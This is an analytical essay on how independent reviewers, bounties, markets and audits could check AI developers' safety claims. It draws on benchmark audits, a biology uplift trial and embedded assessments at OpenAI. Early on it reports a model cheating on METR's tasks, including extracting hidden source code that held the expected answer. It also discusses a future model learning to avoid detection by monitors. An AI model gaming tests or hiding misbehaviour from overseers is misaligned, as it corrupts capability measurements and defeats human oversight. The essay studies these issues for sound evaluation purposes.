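Estimates for the best models depend on a small number of long tasks. After METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks took an expert eight hours or more.

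METR (2026) caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method the task ruled out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it chose to score these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
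|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. A horizon is the task length at which success crosses 50%, so scoring a handful of long tasks differently can change it greatly. The interval for the middle horizon estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

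None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting every cheat as a failure could understate the model's ability, because it may have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR didn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

SCORE's replication rate also depended on the criterion, ranging from 29% to 75%. METR had a standard rule before it tested Sol, so a bet on Sol's time horizon would have paid out on 11.3 hours, but having the rule in advance would not have made 11.3 hours a good estimate.

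METR nevertheless judged that Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this judgment on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgment may well be right, but METR's own measurement did little to support it.

Sol cheated and hid things fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which OpenAI reported to METR. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But it added that it might worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. Both inferences are reasonable, and together they mean that a clean record isn't enough to show whether a model would behave well unobserved. METR says that checking this requires deep access to a company's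 internal systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide.

For this evaluation, OpenAI gave METR both the final model and a version without its usual safeguards, along with the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. It also points out that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

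METR got better terms for a wider report on several companies, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies had no right to approve it, but METR says this pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability either.

### Errors in the tests

A reviewer can also challenge a measurement by showing that the test is faulty. Two audits in summer 2026 found that faults were common even in well-known tests.

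OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July, covers SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark whose tasks come from the history of real software projects. A model gets a description of a change and writes the code, which must pass hidden tests. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI first ran an automated filter, which flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had AI agents examine each flagged task several times, with access to the project's files, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced software engineers reviewed each of these tasks and formed their own view before looking at the automated analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the full set), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimated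 that about 30% of the full set was broken.

That could be too low. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any faults it missed are still there.

The faults both raised and lowered scores. Some hidden tests rejected correct code because they checked for details that the description never mentioned. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete code. Misleading descriptions led models to implement the wrong behaviour. Overly strict tests are the more dangerous fault in a safety claim because they make a model look less capable than it is.

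The high scores are also somewhat suspect. A model that passes 80.3% of the 731 tasks passes about 587. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of the model's passes were on broken tasks. Some of those passes may reflect good work, since a task can be unfair and still solvable, but others may not. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

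In February, OpenAI gave up on an older version of the test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It withdrew that recommendation five months later. Such scores matter for safety because OpenAI uses them in decisions about releasing models, and it acknowledges that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases.

The other audit covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and others reviewed them. After second reviews of a random sample, Epoch AI estimated that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. It said it would expand its expert reviews and its error bounty, which is already an example of paid error-hunting in AI evaluation.

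The true rate was more than eight times the earlier estimate. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. People then checked the flags, and Epoch released the corrected set on 12 June. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, so 42% had needed correction or removal.

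Mathematicians had already reviewed all of those problems before publication. Finding most of the errors required new tools, and human experts had to confirm them. Outsiders could have done little of this work, because Epoch has made only 12 of the remaining problems public. Keeping the rest private does prevent models from learning the answers. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has exclusive access to a subset.

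Errors like these suit a bounty well because an expert can confirm a wrong answer or a hidden requirement without deciding whether a model is safe. But the errors may have little effect on a safety claim.

### What companies have promised

On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, matching a promise Anthropic had just made. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that the company had signed agreements with four organizations.

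| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training |

METR's assessment covers one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

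*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes some of the rules on what Apollo can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. These rules are an improvement on giving a developer an unrestricted right to block a conclusion.

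Critics say the agreements fall well short of Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors get some of the resources its researchers use, including source code and training data. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment team and chooses which staff they can speak to. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. According to thezvi, the most important omission is that none of the four firms will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the pilots as a first step, which seems fair for voluntary projects.

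In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI also wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news article by 卜, describes how OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training would work. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and separately estimates the risk in a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can stop the training run. Auditors get enough access to verify the argument.

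By 18 November, OpenAI had said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It named two bodies that might review or oversee its decisions, an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board, so on this account the final judgement stays inside the organization.

Plans for common rules are less settled. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic intend to form a standards body by early 2027. At the start of December, InfoCom reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross a limit. Altman and Brockman left open who would enforce this and what part governments might play.

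### Government measures and the missing reward

OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that the signatories agreed to independent assessments of their safety controls, and that the four pilots support this commitment.

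State measures go further towards making review routine. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. Developers can't decline a required audit the way most authors have in effect declined review by ERROR, and a registry makes it easier to see who is doing the checking. But neither annual audits nor a registry gives auditors more money for finding a serious flaw.

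The companies' promises also don't tie pay to the errors found. As announced, the embedded assessments offer access and a chance to publish, but no payment that rises with the severity of the findings. Whoever writes OpenAI's dissenting report has the job closest to an ERROR reviewer's, which is to look for faults in somebody else's argument. But that person works for the company, and the guidelines as reported include no bonus for finding a fault. The guidelines do make the senior leader in charge of a training run answerable for its safety case in performance reviews.

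Future access may matter more to assessors than money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to arrange a longer assessment in early 2027, with access to more models. METR and OpenAI haven't yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment. An assessor hoping for further access has some reason to avoid a fight with the developer. But missing a danger could ruin the assessor's reputation, so these pressures don't all favour the developer.

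Employees who help outsiders may run a greater risk. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with an earlier METR investigation of the company. OpenAI said it fired them for breaking rules on handling sensitive information, not because of their safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Whoever is right, employees now have a reason to be careful when deciding whether to answer an assessor's questions, and they get no reward for answering.

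## Deciding whether a flaw is real, in science and in AI safety

When an outsider finds a flaw in a safety claim and the developer denies that it is a flaw, someone has to decide who is right. In science, ERROR settles such disputes with an expert's verdict after the authors have replied, and SCORE settled them with a new test and a preset criterion. The dispute over Dana-Farber's papers went through a legal process. How well each method would work for AI depends on the kind of claim. A trial published in February 2026 is a useful test case because it bears on whether AI could help an untrained person make a virus.

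### Four successes against five

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on low-risk versions of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

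In the AI group 5.2% of participants succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those percentages represent four people and five, so two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The result is therefore weak evidence for a developer that might cite it to show its models don't help novices. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

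The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The observed rate was much lower, and they calculate that this left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed at least 13 for its success rate to be significantly higher. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

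The individual tasks provide more information because more people completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (69% against 55%). Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks, in an analysis they designed after seeing the results, and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the probability that AI helped at least slightly at 85.5%. So the trial is reasonable evidence that AI models from mid-2025 didn't make novices many times more capable, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

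### What an expert's verdict can settle

An ERROR reviewer could begin by running the analysis code, which is public. The data availability statement lists the preregistration and the analysis plan but no individual participants' results, so the reviewer might have to ask for those. The paper also contains at least one small discrepancy. According to the overview, the cell culture task required more than 85% living cells at three successive stages, but according to the methods section, the first stage required only 70%.

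The reviewer would also look at changes to the plan. After the laboratory work ended, Hong and colleagues cut the threshold for successful virus production to a fifth of the original, because they had given participants too little material to reach the original threshold. They also replaced the planned significance test, which is unreliable when so few people succeed. They made both changes before learning which participants had used AI, and they disclosed them, so there is little reason to suspect them of steering the result. A reviewer could still ask how many people would have succeeded under the old threshold.

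The conclusion is more debatable. Hong and colleagues write in their abstract that AI "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. ERROR counts statistics that don't support a conclusion as an error, and a reviewer could object that the trial would probably have missed a substantial increase. Hong and colleagues could reply that they had reported the low power and wide intervals. A recommender would then probably find a minor error or none. If a developer cited the trial to claim that its models gave novices no meaningful help, the same objection would be enough to reject the claim.

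An expert with the records can settle whether four people succeeded and whether the authors analysed the results correctly, but competent people reach different judgements about whether the trial shows that a model is safe to release. *No single recipe for research?*, published by UOC, a university whose researcher took part in SCORE's robustness study, reports that all five analysts agreed with the original conclusion in only 34% of the studies.

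Knowing the subject doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median virologist expected 30% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, expected 8% and 16%. That difference could be partly chance, since there were only 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, but a panel reviewing safety claims would do well to include people from outside the field.

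### What a new test can settle

Active Site plans to repeat the trial, and traders could bet on the result. The obvious contract, paying $1 if the AI group did significantly better in the repeat, would have a price that was a poor guide to danger. If the repeat had the same number of participants and the same success rate without AI, a trader who was certain that AI doubled the odds of success should pay only about 36 cents, because the trial would probably miss the effect.

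A safety claim needs a different criterion, because under this one a weak test favours the developer. In a repeat, the developer could instead have to rule out help above a stated limit, such as a doubling of the success rate. A small sample would then count against the developer. If AI gave no help and about 6.6% of people succeeded, the trial would need roughly 500 people in each group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling.

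Whether repeating Hong and colleagues' trial with a 2026 model would be a replication depends on the claim being tested. They studied mid-2025 models, so their result could still be correct even if a newer model helped novices. The repeat would be a fair test of the claim that AI models in general can't turn novices into virus makers. The original trial also mixed models, since OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to participants on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended.

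The new trial could include three groups: people with the internet only, people with the 2025 models and people with a 2026 model. Comparing the first two groups would test the original finding, and comparing the last two would show whether AI had become more helpful. The internet group would also retest the 6.6% baseline, which matters because experts had disagreed about how capable novices are without AI.

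One repeat may still not be enough to tell whether a finding holds. The thirteen criteria that SCORE used often gave different answers, and *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) tested how reliable such methods are with samples like SCORE's. None could reliably show whether a replication had succeeded, because one original study and one repeat often contain too little information. A preset criterion always settles the bet, though it may take several trials to find out whether the original result is real.

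### What a legal process can settle

In the Dana-Farber case, the Justice Department could demand documents, which neither ERROR nor METR can do. Suppose a developer tells a federal agency that its model gives novices no laboratory help, citing the trial, and wins a contract. If the developer had also run an unpublished trial that showed a large effect, investigators could obtain the results and employees' messages about them.

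A court could then decide whether the developer had knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, but the case would not cover an honest mistake, however dangerous. The standard of proof is also too high for safety decisions. In a civil fraud case, the accuser has to show that the claim is more likely false than true, but even a 20% chance that it is false should worry someone deciding whether to release a model.

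The table applies the three methods to claims about the kind of AI help that the trial studied.

| Claim | Expert's verdict | New test | Legal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measurement:** 4 of 77 people using AI succeeded | Can settle it with access to the records | Can check whether the result recurs, but not whether the original count was right | Can establish whether someone knowingly misreported it |
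| **Inference:** the models can't help a novice make a dangerous virus | Gives an informed opinion | Can refute it, or support it if the test resembles real use | Can establish whether the developer knew it was false |
| **Forecast:** fewer than 100 users will seek such help next year | Can only assess the reasoning | Next year's records settle it | Can establish whether the developer was sincere |
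| **Untested conditions:** the models wouldn't help a trained team with better software | Can point out missing evidence | Can refute it but not prove it | Can establish only what the developer knew |

### Who should judge

In an ordinary software bounty, the company that wrote the faulty code judges the report. Bugcrowd, which runs bounty programmes for other firms, lets the owner of each programme decide how urgent a bug is. This often works because a company that dismisses a serious bug may get hacked. But an AI developer that dismisses a valid objection to a safety claim can keep selling the model, and other people may suffer most of the harm.

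The developer also holds most of the evidence, and what it hands over can affect the verdict. A checker who sees only a paper's final data can't examine the authors' decisions about what to exclude. Likewise, a judge who sees only a table of final test scores can learn little about how the developer chose which attempts to count.

ERROR depends on volunteers, so it can't do much when authors withhold files. But a regulator or customer could treat a claim as unproven if the developer withholds the evidence for it. This seems fair, because the developer is asking others to accept a risk and usually knows more about the model than anyone else. Some records contain trade secrets or dangerous information, but the developer could show them to a judge without publishing them.

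The judge should therefore be independent of both the developer and the challenger, the outsider rewarded for finding flaws. Neither side should control a decision that affects its own payment. Hong and colleagues went further in their trial by not telling the staff who assessed the samples which group each came from. Similarly, in AI evaluations, people who don't know which company made a model could decide which attempts count as cheating before anyone calculates the score. METR's test result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that decision.

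Some conflicts of interest are harder to remove. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers. The forum had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication, and employees of several AI companies helped with the trial's design and operations. Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority over the design. The result doesn't look slanted, but AI companies supply much of the money, models and expertise for this research, so finding a judge with no connection to them could be difficult.

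A second judge would also help. The recommender who found a major error in the police killings paper was doing the job for the first time, according to a message that ERROR (2025) reposted. Their reasoning was sound, but nobody else had to agree with it. The software company GitHub requires at least two of its security engineers to agree on how severe a bug is before it pays a bounty, according to *How is the bounty reward determined?*

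### How serious is one broken step?

ERROR graded the flaws in Joel and colleagues' paper as minor because the paper's test on a separate sample supported its conclusion. Software companies use similar reasoning. GitHub points out that an otherwise critical bug can have little effect if another part of the system blocks the attack.

A safety case can have backups too. Suppose a developer argues that a novice is unlikely to make a dangerous virus because the model gives poor advice, filters block dangerous questions, and suppliers check orders for DNA. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. If a reviewer shows that the filters don't work at all, that figure rises to 1%. The developer may still be able to say that the risk is low, but the flaw makes it ten times higher.

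A grading system based only on whether the conclusion survives could rate this a minor flaw. It would be better to grade the flaw by how much it changes the estimated risk and whether the new estimate exceeds a limit that the developer set beforehand. With the filters broken, the safety case would fail under a limit of 0.5% and survive under a limit of 2%, but the reviewer would deserve a substantial reward either way. The estimate also depends on the safeguards failing independently. If one clever user could get around both the filters and the supplier checks, the original 0.1% was far too low.

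Other arguments depend on a single result. In the trial, 69% of the AI group succeeded at cell culture, but only 16% succeeded at assembling DNA. A developer might argue that novices can't make a virus because they get stuck on the DNA task. This argument could fail if the DNA figures were wrong, but a similar error in the cell culture figures would barely affect it. It could also fail even if the trial had no errors, because newer biology models, as Hong and colleagues note, make fewer mistakes in the analysis that DNA assembly requires.

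Rewards based on damage can also discourage useful reports. Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy* says that the company usually gives a lower severity rating to a bug that attackers could exploit only with another, undiscovered bug. This is sensible for most software, but in a safety case with several safeguards, whoever finds the first flaw might earn very little, and so might whoever finds the second without knowing about the first. A bounty program for safety claims should pay for each broken safeguard and then reassess the whole argument. Google's panel starts by considering the most dangerous attack it can think of, which would be a good rule for AI as well.

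### Why markets struggle with dangerous models

Some of these arguments over severity would matter less if a market could estimate the risk directly. Traders could buy a contract that pays $1 if a model contributes to a serious attack within a year of its release. But if the developer withholds the model as too dangerous, nobody will find out what would have happened, and the organizers will have to cancel the bets.

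This gives a trader little reason to warn anyone. Suppose the contract costs 5 cents and she thinks the risk is 30%. If she buys enough to push the price up and the developer responds by not releasing the model, she only gets her money back, so she can profit only if the developer ignores the warning.

As Liu and colleagues describe it, a decision market can restore traders' incentive to be truthful only if every option has some chance of being chosen. For AI models, that would mean occasionally releasing one that traders consider dangerous. If they put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and a lottery released such a model 1% of the time, each lottery would carry a 0.2% risk of catastrophe. Cutting the chance of release to one in 10,000 would greatly reduce this risk, but winning shares would have to pay 10,000 times as much, and almost nobody would collect.

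Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to score even when a developer releases the model, because there are almost no outcomes to compare them with. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters for the probability that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If the risk stayed constant from year to year, even a century without such an outbreak would favour the 0.005% forecast over the 1% forecast by less than three to one.

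### Betting on what someone can measure

Markets could avoid these problems by covering near-term questions with measurable answers. Traders might bet on whether an independent evaluator will obtain the same score as the developer, or on how many people will succeed in a repeat of the biology trial. They would learn the answer within months, and evaluators could test a few randomly chosen claims without releasing anything dangerous. Liu and colleagues proposed similar markets for published AI research in 2020, with separate bets on whether a method works when someone reruns the code, uses new data or writes a new version from scratch.

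If traders in a replication market doubted a developer's score, the low price could help evaluators decide what to check first. The market's organizers would have to bar people who already knew the answer, such as the developer's employees, and decide how close two scores must be to count as the same. Earlier replication markets handled similar problems fairly well.

But reproducing a score doesn't show that the score supports the safety claim. If an evaluator reanalysed the biology trial and got four successes against five, people who had bet on a match would win, even though the trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect. An evaluator who ran a programming test with broken tasks could also get the same misleading score as the developer.

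The choice of test can matter more than whether its result can be reproduced. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports that novices using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those participants solved biology problems on computers, whereas Active Site's participants had to do the physical work. A market on either result could be accurate, but the two would give very different impressions of the danger. A market that covers only one test can't show which test is more relevant, so someone still has to judge that.

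Parry and colleagues' forecasters tried to connect a measurable result to the risk people care about, a major outbreak. Their median estimate of that risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded in a future trial. A market could forecast the trial's result and settle bets on it clearly, but the 0.7% estimate would still be expert opinion.

The forecasters expected AI to help in the original trial. Their median prediction was that 27% of the AI group would succeed, but only 5.2% did. After learning the result, they predicted only 7% for a repeat with 2026 models. Running the repeat would show whether they had learned from their mistake or overreacted to a result based on four successes.

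### Checking claims before they are out of date

The median time between changes of leader on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities was about seven weeks from February 2024 to June 2026. Hochstrasser (2026), in *Reproducibility isn’t everything*, describes SCORE as a seven-year project, which is long enough for about 52 changes of leader at that median pace.

| Check | Time taken | Changes of leader at one every seven weeks |
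|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report | 10 weeks | 1 or 2 |
| Biology trial, from first session to preprint | 34 weeks | About 5 |
| Dana-Farber case | 20 months | About 12 |
| SCORE | 7 years | About 52 |

A reviewer who needs a year to reach a verdict will often be describing a model that the developer has already replaced, though checking one claim would be a much smaller task than SCORE was. Some earlier safety results also remain useful after a new model takes the lead, because the new model may be only slightly more capable and the old one may still have many users.

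The biology trial ran for 34 weeks, and preparation had begun earlier. METR (2026) published an account by one of the trial's senior authors, who puts the cost at $1.9 million and says the work took a four-person team more than a year. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four frontier models came out during the trial.

He proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies can run on every model. If a trial showed that a quick test had missed a danger, the developer could strengthen the model's safeguards. But he warns that this works only when the developer can reverse its decision and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A company can add filters to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

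AI systems can flag possible errors far faster than people can decide which ones matter. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, used an AI model to check the data and code for 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them (78%), though some were in the appendices and many may be trivial. A human judge who spent one hour on each flagged article would need more than a year and a half, working full time, so a bounty that accepted every automated report would soon have a long queue.

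## Finding reviewers and giving them access, in science and in AI safety

Before anyone can judge a reported flaw, an author or developer has to agree to a review, someone competent has to do it, and that person needs material to check. ERROR has had trouble with all three. AI developers can afford to pay reviewers much more than ERROR does, but the evidence for their claims is harder to share.

### When developers can say no

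By August 2024, authors had agreed to reviews of only 17 of the 134 papers that ERROR had selected. If AI developers responded the same way, they would submit only 17 of every 134 published safety claims for outside review. If 20 of those 134 claims were unsound, at least 3 unsound claims would get no outside review.

Suppose 20 of 134 claims are unsound and developers submit 17 of the 134 for review. If they chose the 17 at random, reviewers could expect to see two or three unsound claims. If they were half as likely to submit an unsound claim as a sound one, reviewers could expect to see one or two. If they recognized all the unsound claims and held them back, all 17 would pass and the 20 unsound claims would go unreviewed.

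This kind of selection is a bigger worry in AI than in psychology. Many authors didn't answer ERROR's e-mail, and some had lost their data. Both are weak evidence about whether their papers were right. A developer, however, has usually just run the tests behind its claim, so its staff are likely to know where the evidence is weak. A partial sample is also less useful for safety, because a sound review of one model doesn't protect anyone from a model that nobody reviewed.

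Publishing the names of developers that refuse review would put some pressure on them, but not much if most others refuse too, so voluntary review works best once it is already common. In the worst case above, a customer who learns that a developer withheld a claim should raise her estimate that it is unsound only from 15% to 17%. If developers had instead submitted 100 sound claims and withheld 34, including all 20 unsound ones, her estimate should rise to 59%.

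A developer can't refuse an audit required by law, such as the annual ones Illinois plans from 2028, but it may still be able to choose what it claims. Instead of saying that Model M can't help an amateur break into a hospital network, it could say that it tested Model M for this ability and took the results into account. An auditor could confirm that statement without learning anything about the danger. To prevent this, the law would have to list the questions a developer must answer.

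People may also be more guarded in a compulsory audit. METR's most useful finding about Anthropic's sabotage report came from a follow-up question that the company kept investigating after its first answer. In a legal audit, lawyers might answer only what the auditor asked. But legal powers can encourage cooperation, as they did with Dana-Farber. An annual audit could miss several new models, unless the law requires one before each major release.

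### What a review pays

Compulsory audits would increase demand for reviewers, who are already scarce. ERROR pays up to 1,000 francs for a review and up to 2,500 more for finding a severe error. The hourly rate varies because a paper with tidy code might take 20 hours to review, and one with a large, badly labelled data set might take 80.

| Hours worked | Full basic fee, no bonus | Full fee and top bonus |
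|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 francs an hour | 175 francs an hour |
| 40 | 25 | 88 |
| 80 | 13 | 44 |

Nature valued ERROR's 250,000-franc grant at $289,000. At that exchange rate, a postdoctoral researcher on $58,000 a year earns about 24 francs an hour. A review with no bonus pays roughly her normal wage if it takes 40 hours, and half that if it takes 80.

Pay for people who can evaluate advanced AI systems varies widely, but an engineer at an AI company with an assumed salary of $300,000 a year earns about 125 francs an hour. To match that, ERROR would have to offer 5,000 francs for a 40-hour review and 10,000 for an 80-hour one, whether or not the reviewer found anything. Its top bonus would exceed the engineer's pay for the same hours only if the review took less than 28 hours.

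Reviewing a safety case can also take much longer than reviewing a paper. METR and Anthropic took ten weeks to go from first draft to publication. Two such engineers working full time for that long would earn about $115,000. That is 40% of ERROR's four-year grant, though a large AI company could easily afford it.

### Whether higher rewards bring better reviewers

The best evidence on higher rewards comes from software. In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty program, which it had barely changed since 2013. The maximum for a bug in Tier 0, the services where a flaw could have global impact, rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same.

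Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They counted only distinct bugs that Google's staff had confirmed as vulnerabilities, 957 in all from 487 people. The program received 12.94 more bugs a month after the change (95% confidence interval 3.86 to 22.02). The number of bugs did not change significantly in two other Google programs that had kept their posted rewards.

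Wang and colleagues summarize the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the average reward. It was 0.206, so doubling the rewards would bring about 20% more bugs. Their figures imply that monthly reports of confirmed bugs rose from about 37 to about 50, while Google's total spending on them nearly quadrupled.

The response was much stronger for the most valuable bugs. Tier 0 reports rose from 0.33 a month (six in 18 months) to 3.33 a month (20 in six months). The elasticity was 7.24, though with so few bugs the interval runs from 2.20 to 32.44. People already in the program shifted towards these bugs. The number of newcomers didn't rise noticeably, but a small group of them were unusually productive. For a safety bounty, this suggests paying a lot for serious flaws instead of raising every reward.

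But some of the increase may have had other causes. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud services in October 2024, and the publicity may have attracted reports. Two regression tests also gave weaker evidence of a break in July in the overall number of bugs (p-values of 0.09 and 0.095). Wang and colleagues all had Google affiliations and used the company's private data, so outsiders would find their analysis hard to check.

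The result may also not carry over to safety reviews. Google's was the only large bounty program to raise its rewards at the time, so it may have drawn people away from other companies. If every organization that reviews AI safety claims raised its pay, they would mostly compete for the same people until more had trained. Bug hunters can also start on Google's products without asking Google, whereas a safety reviewer may need a model that only the developer can provide, and no reward will help until the developer agrees. ERROR has a similar problem, since paying reviewers more wouldn't persuade authors to answer its e-mails.

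### Reviewers who depend on the developer

Junior psychologists can risk their careers by criticizing a senior colleague. In AI safety, many of the people who understand a model best work for its developer. Others work for a competitor, hope for a job at one of these companies, or need a company's permission to continue their research.

These interests can be far larger than a reviewer's fee. Suppose a former employee holds $500,000 of shares in the developer, and an unfavourable verdict would cut their value by 5%. She would lose $25,000, about six times the most ERROR could pay her for a review. A competitor's employee has the opposite incentive, because an unfavourable verdict might help his company.

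Excluding everyone with such a connection could leave almost nobody. If 100 people can assess a certain kind of claim, and 60 work for developers, 20 are looking for jobs with them and 10 depend on their funding, a strict rule leaves 10. Dividing the review would be more practical, because some parts don't require a career in AI. A statistician can check whether a trial was large enough, and a hospital's network engineer can say whether a mock network resembles a real one. The panel could then question people with closer ties about the model's training without letting them vote on the verdict.

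Who pays the reviewers also matters. The Internet Bug Bounty rewards people who find flaws in widely used free software. According to HackerOne, the company that runs it, each participating company sets an amount, with 10% of its own bounty rates as a guide, and the program offers the total as its reward. AI developers could similarly pay into a shared fund, so that no company paid its own reviewers directly. But if a shared fund stops, every project that relies on it can lose its funding at once. The free software project Node.js had relied on the Internet Bug Bounty since 2016 and had to pause its own bounty when the fund stopped taking new reports in 2026, according to the project's *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

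### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who has a paper's raw data and code can often redo the whole analysis on their own computer, but the material needed to check an AI safety claim may be secret or dangerous.

| Claim about Model M | Material a reviewer would need | Why the developer might withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| It solved 12 of 100 hacking exercises | The exercises, the same version of the model and a log of every attempt | Future models could learn the answers |
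| It can't help an amateur break into a network | The model without its safeguards, and the trial's full records | Attackers could use that version |
| Its training didn't teach it to hide its intentions | Training records and staff who can explain them | Trade secrets |
| Its filters block dangerous requests | The filters' settings and a sample of real conversations | Users' privacy, and the risk of helping people evade the filters |

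A reviewer can run many tests by sending the model questions over the internet. She may need access to its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to study its internal workings or retrain it to reveal hidden abilities. If the weights leaked, anyone with enough computing power could remove the model's safeguards. It is safest for her to work on the developer's computers, but the developer could then watch her tests and change the model to pass them.

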